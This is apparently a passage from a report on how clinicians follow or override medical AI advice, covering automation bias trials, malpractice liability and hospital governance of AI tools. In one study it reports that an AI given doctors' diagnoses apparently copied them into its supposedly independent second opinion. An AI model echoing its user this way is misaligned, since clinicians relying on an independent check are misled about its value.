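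The largest effect comes from an older study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because no real AI was involved, the study measures how far radiologists will follow something labelled as AI.

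Other studies have found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found clear automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, although the pathologists seemed to follow wrong outputs more closely when they were short of time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings of lung samples. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Harm was rare partly because the AI was seldom wrong and partly because the pathologists rarely adopted its errors.

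Experience probably explains some of this spread. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found studies in which experts and people with more confidence in their own judgement were less likely to follow wrong advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, contrasts its results with those of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI. The pilot's participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though on average they said they trusted those less than the correct ones. Because clinicians may doubt an output without overruling it, a hospital can't use surveys of trust, like those of hospital staff in Atlanta, to determine how often its clinicians will override AI.

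### When the AI is right

Doctors also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 endoscopists who watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can turn into cancer. The endoscopists judged whether each video showed cancerous or precancerous tissue, with and without an AI that highlights suspicious areas. In 16% of cases they gave the wrong diagnosis even though the AI was right. When asked why, many could say only that the AI's answer "did not feel right".

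In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own answers. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

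Both papers publish enough counts to work out every term in the formula.

| | Chanda and colleagues | Roser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| AI alone (*a*) | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| Share of AI errors where the doctor ended up right (*c*) | 34% | 36% |
| Share of correct AI answers where the doctor ended up wrong (*w*) | 10% | 19% |
| Break-even value of *w* | 4.8% | 6.3% |
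| Doctors with the AI | 82.6% | 74.5% |

In both studies, the doctors benefited from the AI but rejected its correct answers at two to three times the break-even rate. In more than 90% of those rejections, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the AI's correct one. Doctors rarely abandoned an answer that they and the AI had agreed on.

Doctors' ability to correct AI seems to depend almost entirely on whether they can solve the case without it. In 81 of the 86 cases where the AI was wrong and the doctor's final answer was right, the doctor had already answered correctly before seeing the AI's answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, no physician who started out wrong reached the right answer when CORA was also wrong.

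Results for language models follow a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. A later trial by some of the same researchers found that GPT-4 improved decisions about treatment and care, although the physicians who used it took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

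Wu and colleagues ran their own randomised study in April 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.4. In the study, 101 American generalists wrote plans for cases of the kind that primary care doctors send to specialists for advice. They scored higher with the AI than without it, but still below leading models working alone. Many barely used it. In the cases where they did use it, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything the model suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and the model's own. The doctors therefore knew things that the model had missed, but lacked a good way to combine their knowledge with its suggestions.

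Many errors in such advice are also omissions, which give the doctor nothing to reject. When Wu and colleagues scored the models working without a doctor, omissions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians assessing ear images initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They then accepted its answer in 395 of those, and 96% of the resulting diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 33 of those diagnoses were correct. Senior doctors may have better grounds for disagreeing. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants were right in about 45% of the readings where they and the AI disagreed, compared with 33% for junior residents, so a hospital that always chose the AI's answer over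 a consultant's would lose many correct readings.

The pattern goes well beyond medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination usually did better than the person alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better. Adding AI improved a person's results by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person when the AI was better lowered the AI's results by 0.54 standard deviations, a moderately large loss.

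In nearly all of the medical experiments, the doctor and the model work from the same written case or image, which favours the AI. Override should work better at the bedside, where clinicians can notice things the tool does not take into account, as Adam Hart did.

### Newer models

Most of these trials used models that are no longer the best available. Goh and colleagues used GPT-4, and both the trial with planted errors and the Spanish simulation used GPT-4o. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which hospitals can run on their own computers. Chanda and colleagues also tested models without CORA's search function on case reports published after the models were trained. Llama-4 answered 51% of questions correctly and GPT-5 77%. Digital Health Insights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which a newer language model outperformed both physicians and older models on several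 clinical tasks. One of the researchers said they were "in no way" advocating that AI replace physicians, and they called for trials in real care.

Overriding a better model is less likely to improve results, because the model makes fewer errors and those that remain may be harder to spot. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in JAMA in August argues that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors oversee it could make care worse. The arithmetic supports that argument if clinicians keep rejecting 10% to 19% of correct answers. But these rates come from studies of particular tools, and clinicians may well reject fewer answers as a tool builds a good record. They may also check it less carefully, in which case *c* would fall along with *w*.

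Doctors who use AI do not necessarily perform worse than the AI alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports an American trial of a GPT-4 system that set out where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 82% to 85% with the system and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of doctors who used it.

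### Medication alerts and the near-hard stop

Before machine learning, hospitals already had decades of experience with clinicians overriding software, mainly systems that warn prescribers about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Most of these warnings are soft stops, which let the user proceed. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

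A high override rate can mean that clinicians are careless or that the alerts are poor. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined a sample of overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. A hospital that only counts overrides of an AI tool can't tell whether the clinicians or the tool are at fault. It has to review a sample of cases, including some where the clinician agreed with the tool, to find out whether clinicians were right to override or accept its output.

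Clinicians can also trust older software too much, even when they ignore many of its good warnings. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from a heart tracing. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners as a result. The paper also cites an experiment in which faulty prescribing alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

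If clinicians override too many good alerts, a hospital could remove the option with a hard stop, which blocks an action until someone else clears it. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a near-hard stop in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians, reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding.

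The block worked as intended. Clinicians went at least ten minutes without reordering the drug after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But four patients had delays in needed treatment, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin, so the trial ended early.

In the formula, a hard stop sets both *c* and *w* to zero, so the rule alone determines what patients get. That may be worthwhile if the rule is almost never wrong and its errors are mild. A warning against combining two drugs is fairly reliable, but some patients need both, and a prescriber who knows that must have a quick way to override the warning. The trial is a strong reason to keep override even where clinicians use it badly. It doesn't show that every hard stop is harmful, since it tested one alert and the decision to end the trial was based on four patients.

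### Explanations and citations

The most popular remedy for poor overrides is to have the AI explain its advice. Most staff in the Atlanta survey said explanations would increase their trust, but more trust helps only when the AI is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which reviews experiments on how people use AI advice, reports that explanations make people more likely to accept advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

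Medical studies mostly support this. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that recommendations from deliberately biased AI models reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. According to *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly found that showing physicians a model's written reasoning did not undo the influence of its misleading answers.

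Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the best result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work through 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis alone added 5 points and a ranked list of possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

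Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice give that claim little support. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6% of the time. They followed the wrong first choice on the list of diagnoses in up to 80% of cases. Step-by-step prompting also made GPT-4 slightly more accurate. The benefit may have come mainly from getting radiologists to accept correct answers, which is still useful because rejecting them greatly reduces accuracy.

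Citations can similarly lead physicians to abandon correct answers. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians judged whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it and 34% of the time if none did. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

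Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary citation quality, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Even so, a committee shouldn't assume that clinicians will catch errors just because a tool shows its sources.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display tells the clinician how likely an output is to be right. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Each case's rating was the average of three other language models' judgements.

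Physicians who saw the display, which combined a general accuracy figure with a traffic light, scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and Qazi and colleagues tested the two parts only together. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to detect. Real errors often come from gaps that several models share, and in those cases the traffic light would show green for a wrong answer. Still, of all the remedies, this one has the best direct evidence that it helps doctors who face wrong advice. Similar scores could also be used to decide which cases an otherwise autonomous AI system passes to a clinician.

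### Judging the case first

In a study of 70 American doctors, Everett and colleagues found that those who worked through each case before consulting the AI did no better than those who saw its analysis first, although recording their own judgement first should protect clinicians from being steered by the AI. Overall scores were 82% for the group that judged first and 85% for the group that saw the AI first, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to the patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

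Most of the doctors who judged first had to give the AI their diagnoses, and it appears to have copied them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the clinician's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

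In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians committed to an answer before seeing CORA's. They were right and CORA was wrong in 48 cases, yet they abandoned the right answer in 17 of them. Recording a first judgement is still useful, because without it a hospital can't tell whether a clinician who agrees with the AI has checked its answer or merely followed it.

### Training and feedback

Every physician in both Pakistani trials had taken a course on AI, but planted errors still lowered their scores in the earlier trial. So this training does not eliminate automation bias. It may reduce the bias, but neither trial included untrained physicians for comparison.

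Clinicians may also struggle to learn a tool's weaknesses by using it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with an AI that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond strongly to a drug and those who would not. Physicians treated a series of patients and saw the results, but had difficulty learning from them that the two groups responded equally. In practice the feedback is usually worse, because results arrive late or go to somebody else. A hospital that wants its staff to learn when a tool fails probably has to collect the failures and show them to staff.

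### Loss of skill through reliance

Deskilling is the decline in a clinician's ability to do a task unaided after long reliance on automation. It matters for override because the doctors who corrected AI errors were nearly always those who could solve the case themselves. If reliance on AI erodes that ability, *c* falls even if clinicians remain just as watchful.

The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of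 the drop, but a fall of that size within months is a serious warning about deskilling.

Short experiments can't settle the question. When Roser and colleagues took the AI away, endoscopists became less confident but no less accurate. However, the endoscopists were watching videos they had already assessed with the AI's help, so they may have remembered the answers.

AHRQ raises a related concern about software that writes up consultations. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, so a doctor who no longer writes notes may recall less about the patient and be less likely to notice omissions in a generated note.

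Aviation went through a similar change in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots shifted pilots' work from flying to supervising. Pilots missed warnings, trusted the system too much and lost some of their manual skill. AHRQ credits research, redesign and training with reducing these problems, and recommends the same approach for healthcare. For example, a hospital could have clinicians regularly work through some cases without the AI and compare their results over time.

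## Who answers for harm when a clinician follows or overrules the AI?

When a patient is harmed in care that involved AI, the clinician is usually the first to be held responsible, although the developer and the hospital can be liable too. Under American negligence law, a clinician's liability depends on whether their decision was reasonable, so they can be wrong without being liable. But in experiments, mock jurors tend to judge doctors more harshly for rejecting AI advice than for following it. This gives doctors a legal reason to defer to AI even when they have doubts.

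### The four cases

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The usual test for a breach is whether the clinician fell below the skill and care of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty, according to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES).

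Suppose a woman takes warfarin to stop clots forming on her mechanical heart valve. She falls and hits her head, and an AI tool flags a small bleed on her brain scan. Her doctor can follow the AI and stop the warfarin, which raises her risk of a stroke, or overrule it and continue the drug, which is dangerous if she really is bleeding.

| | Doctor follows the AI and stops warfarin | Doctor overrules the AI and continues warfarin |
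|---|---|---|
| **AI right: she has a bleed** | She gets the correct treatment. If a clot causes a stroke anyway, a court would ask whether the doctor managed that risk and explained it to her. | The bleed grows. A court would ask whether a reasonably competent doctor could have dismissed the flag, and whether stopping warfarin would have prevented the harm. |
| **AI wrong: she has no bleed** | A clot causes a stroke. A court would ask whether a reasonably competent doctor would have noticed the AI's mistake, and whether warfarin would have prevented the stroke. | She stays well, so she has no injury to sue over. |

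A doctor who continued the warfarin because an older scan showed the same harmless spot would have a good defence, even if the AI turned out to be right, while one who stopped it without looking at the scan would have a poor one. Hashimoto and colleagues say that a surgeon can be negligent for "blindly" following a recommendation that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. Courts expect doctors to verify critical information themselves, so they have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software.

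Correct overrides rarely reach a court, because the patient usually comes to no harm. A doctor might overrule ten false alarms without anyone noticing, then be sued when a patient is harmed after the eleventh override.

Few real cases show how juries would apply these rules. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a slide deck on a malpractice insurance website, notes that few negligent injuries lead to claims and that there is little evidence of claims over software. Researchers have therefore tested how people judge invented cases.

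### How mock jurors judge treatment decisions

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor treating ovarian cancer. Each participant read one of four versions of the case. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times higher, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The analysis covered the 1,356 people who remained after comprehension checks and other exclusions.

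In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas American juries weigh testimony from experts each side hires. The table gives the average ratings, where higher means a lower risk of liability.

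| | Standard dose advised, doctor accepts | Standard dose advised, doctor rejects | High dose advised, doctor accepts | High dose advised, doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, later study | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All four groups rated the doctor lowest for rejecting advice to give the standard dose. That doctor had both disagreed with the AI and given an unusual treatment, so the low rating reflects more than a penalty for overruling the AI. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it than if the AI had advised against it, and the difference was the same for the high dose.

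A doctor therefore has a clear incentive to follow conventional advice, but a weaker one to follow unconventional advice. Americans in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who accepted the high dose, and in the later study no group showed a significant preference. Rejecting unconventional advice and giving standard care thus offered no extra protection, although legal scholars had expected it to.

Tacconelli and colleagues say that their American results replicate the earlier ones. The pattern is the same, but the AI's support helped the doctor by only 0.42 points in the later study, about a third as much as in 2020. Attitudes may have changed, or the difference may come from the new survey panel and the slightly different question.

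The treatment always harmed the patient, so doctors who accepted the advice had followed a bad recommendation, and doctors who rejected it had overruled what Tobia and colleagues treat as correct advice. The American participants were more forgiving of doctors who followed bad advice. However, they heard no expert witnesses, did not deliberate with other jurors, and judged only cases in which harm had already happened. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is very confident that the AI's advice would hurt the patient should still reject it, because avoiding the injury matters more than having a better defence afterwards.

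### How mock jurors judge missed diagnoses

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by the radiology AI company AZmed, gives the main figures. For the brain bleed, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable if the AI had found it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

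The radiologist made the same mistake in each comparison but looked more careless when the AI had given the correct answer. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Radiologists seem to have gained little protection when the AI also missed the problem, according to the podcast Code & Cure.

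When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A hospital that measures its tools' false alarms could therefore help its staff defend reasonable overrides. For example, if a jury were judging a nurse who overruled a sepsis alert, it would be important for them to know that most of the model's alerts are false alarms. But the study measured only opinions about an invented case, so it does not support the suggestion in AZmed's title that disclosing error rates prevents lawsuits.

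In a follow-up published in Nature Health in March 2026, the same team tested the radiologist's workflow, again using mock jurors and a hypothetical malpractice case (Penn State, *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). Fewer participants found against the radiologist if he or she had reviewed the scan twice, but 53% still did (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). The study did not establish whether reviewing the scan twice also helps when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

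A second reading takes some of the time that AI is supposed to save. It may also protect the radiologist more than the patient, since Everett and colleagues found no benefit from having doctors judge each case before seeing the AI's analysis.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Radiology Business that radiologists are under pressure to agree with AI because a disagreement that proves wrong will count against them. A radiologist who doubts a flag can avoid that risk by reporting it anyway and recommending another test. Radiologists would then wrongly override the AI less often, but they would also correct fewer of its mistakes, and more patients would have unnecessary tests.

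### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, wants developers and health systems to carry more of the liability. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework for deciding who should answer for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the framework builds on the AMA's earlier guidance on how organisations should govern such tools.

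The AMA's framework gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. Doctors have little control over how AI tools are developed or introduced, so the AMA thinks they shouldn't be expected to be the barrier between those tools and patient harm (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). The AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, which can shift the cost of a claim to the customer (Bruce, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, 2026).

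Two weeks later the AMA called for new state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA also wants any hospital, insurer or technology vendor that requires the use of a particular tool to be responsible if the tool makes a harmful error.

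This position is consistent with an earlier objection by the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld, who said, according to Law360, that guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards conflicted with the association's belief in "shared liability". Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the guidance's emphasis on physicians and thought hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

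### The surgeons' version

The SAGES white paper divides responsibility among the same three parties, but mostly describes how existing law could apply to them. A developer could be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or failure to warn of a tool's limits. A hospital could be negligent if it used an unverified tool, neglected updates or kept using a tool that performed badly. In the warfarin example, the developer might be liable for failing to warn that the AI often mistakes old scars for bleeding, and the hospital for failing to install a correction.

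Surgeons remain responsible for the final decision. Hashimoto and colleagues cite interviews in which surgeons generally accept that they are the "captain of the ship", and argue that surgeons cannot hand their judgement over to AI. The AMA also wants physicians to keep using their own judgement, but it is asking legislators to limit their liability for doing so.

The surgeons' paper suggests certifying clinicians to use particular AI tools, with training on how each tool fails and when to overrule it. Certification would give surgeons evidence that they were competent to use the tool. It could also create a new ground for a claim, because a surgeon who lacked a certificate and did not tell the patient might have breached the rules on informed consent, even if the operation met the standard of care.

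Hospitals could face more liability as professional guidance becomes more specific. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a viewpoint in JAMA, discusses guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health-system group. The viewpoint suggests that a doctor who is sued could use such guidance to argue that the hospital is responsible. A hospital without the means to comply would then be "in a bind".

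### Contracts that move the cost

An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to a contract to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A hospital and an AI developer would each prefer that the other bear the losses if the developer's tool injures a patient. AI vendors may resist broad indemnities, according to *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

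Developers can also state in disclaimers that clinicians are responsible for every decision. The KevinMD opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) argues that such terms were acceptable for appointment software but not for software that writes a suicide risk assessment. It says companies should state how well their tools perform, define their intended use and offer real indemnities.

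Bettelheim and Owens report that in an Alabama wrongful death case involving a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The doctors' power to overrule the software thus helped protect the company that made it. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim and Owens that courts around the country are finding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

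### Can doctors keep the last word without the blame?

The AMA argues for new laws partly because AI can make errors that a doctor has no realistic way of finding. An AI system may misjudge how urgent a case is without the doctor in charge knowing, or recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results. The doctor can overrule the AI in theory but has no reason to. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes a "no-win" situation in which physicians answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand.

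Negligence law already gives doctors some protection, because a doctor who misses an error that no reasonably competent colleague would have caught has not breached the standard of care. But the doctor may have to defend a lawsuit to prove this, and the result could depend on how the court defines reasonable care. In experiments, trained doctors often follow wrong AI advice. A court that compares doctors with their colleagues might excuse many of those mistakes, but one that expects doctors to verify critical information independently might not.

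Excusing the doctor can also leave the patient without compensation. The NSO slides raise the question of whether developers owe patients a duty of care when a human is in the loop. If developers have no such duty, the doctor could say the error was undetectable while the developer says the doctor should have detected it. The AMA's proposal to make AI companies carry insurance would help only if the law also made those companies liable.

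Those who want doctors to stay responsible reply that professional judgement means little if the professional does not answer for it. Some support for this comes from the AMA's own side. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the association insists doctors must remain central to care and cannot be replaced. According to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one speaker on an AMA panel said that physicians who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also called for developers to be required to disclose what their tools can and cannot do.

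That reply works best for errors a clinician can see at the bedside, such as a sepsis protocol that calls for fluids in a patient with a dialysis catheter. It is much weaker when the AI has used an outdated diagnosis that the clinician cannot check, because the clinician never made a judgement about it. Dividing liability according to what each party could know and control would cover both cases.

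The AMA's proposed legal shield may not achieve that division, because it depends on what "used as intended" means. If a developer's instructions tell doctors to verify every output, a doctor who misses an error may not have used the tool as intended, and the instructions could restore the protection that the developer's disclaimers no longer provide. The shield also seems to favour doctors who follow AI. A doctor who causes harm by overruling correct advice might get no protection, because the harm comes from the doctor's decision rather than a faulty product. Unless legislators also protect reasonable overrides, the new law could strengthen the incentive to defer to the AI.

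## How does a hospital committee review an AI tool before use?

An AI governance committee decides on a tool after other people have done most of the review. A clinical leader argues for adopting it, and data scientists check the developer's evidence and test the tool on data from the hospital's own patients. The committee can then approve the tool, attach conditions, ask for a pilot or refuse. For a sepsis alert, the most useful evidence comes from a silent trial, in which the software runs on live local data but clinicians do not see its output.

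Hospitals have no standard procedure for reviewing an AI tool before use. Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 89 people, most from American health organisations, and identified eight decision points between choosing a problem and retiring a tool. Interviewees said they had no agreed way to decide whether to adopt or abandon a tool. Plenty of guidance now exists, but a systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (2026), found that only six of 19 published frameworks define AI governance.

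### Request, owner and risk tier

Advocate Health, a large health system in the American Southeast and Midwest, has published one of the more detailed review procedures. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* that each request needs a "business owner", who must be a clinical leader if the tool is clinical. The owner fills in a form covering the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the worst that could happen, the evidence on performance and any FDA approval. Wells and colleagues say reviewers must be able to reject requests that lack adequate documentation, because otherwise they waste time searching for it.

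*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the assessment that every proposed AI system must undergo at Stanford Health Care in California, known as FURM (for fair, useful and reliable models). Stanford names three owners, one who represents the clinical service, one who controls the budget and one who is responsible for the computing. For a sepsis alert, the clinical owner might be the head of the emergency department. If no clinician will take that role, the hospital should refuse the tool, because nobody would be answerable for it on the ward.

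Reviewers also ask whether the problem needs AI. Kim and colleagues' interviewees described many cases in which simple rule-based software would have solved the problem more cheaply and transparently.

At Advocate, a data scientist then sorts the tool by risk using ten screening questions, such as whether it could cause more than minor harm and whether users would struggle to understand how it reached its output. A tool that raises no concern on any question counts as low-risk and skips the in-depth review, as about half of the tools have so far. A sepsis alert can't skip it, because one question is whether the tool supports the diagnosis or treatment of disease. A single high-risk answer in the in-depth review sends the tool to the governance committee.

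A tool can receive a lower risk rating if clinicians can override it. Advocate can rate a tool that could do more than minor harm as moderate-risk if the workflow controls the risk, for instance by having a person review the output before acting. Moderate-risk tools do not have to go to the committee. Since trained doctors often follow wrong AI advice, reviewers should first ask who will check the output, how much time they will have and whether anyone has shown that such checks catch errors.

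### The developer's evidence and the local test

Data scientists ask the developer how it built and tested the tool, which patients the data came from and whether accuracy differs between groups. Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that vendors often lacked this information or would not share it. Advocate treats a tool as high-risk if the evidence is insufficient, or if nobody can explain the model and it could do more than minor harm. Wells and colleagues have found that many tools need further research or a pilot before the evidence would support using them.

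The hospital then runs the tool on its own data. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, requires this for both purchased and in-house tools. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, report that UW Health's reviewers measure accuracy, the rate of alarms and how many patients staff must evaluate for each case they find. Advocate waives the local test if outside evidence is strong enough or the local data closely resemble the developer's, as they may in radiology. A sepsis alert should not get that exemption, because hospitals have needed very different cut-offs for the same model.

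Testing on old records can make a tool look better than it is. Much of the measured accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model, for example, came from data that reflected doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. Some of the recorded diagnoses may also be wrong. A committee has good reason to refuse a tool that does poorly on old records, but even a good result justifies only a silent trial.

### The silent trial

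Callahan and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model that scores every patient admitted to intensive care but displays no alerts. Data scientists check that the data arrive as intended, that inputs and scores resemble those in the historical test, and that neither changes during the trial. Kim and colleagues' interviewees said this kind of testing can take many months. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), British researchers tested a chest X-ray tool the same way, hiding its output from radiologists, and used the results to choose its settings.

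*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found no formal guidance on silent trials and wide variation in how researchers report them. A committee therefore has to set its own pass mark, and should do so before the trial starts so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

Suppose a hospital silently runs a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. The tool flags 80% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other patients unflagged (its specificity).

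| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

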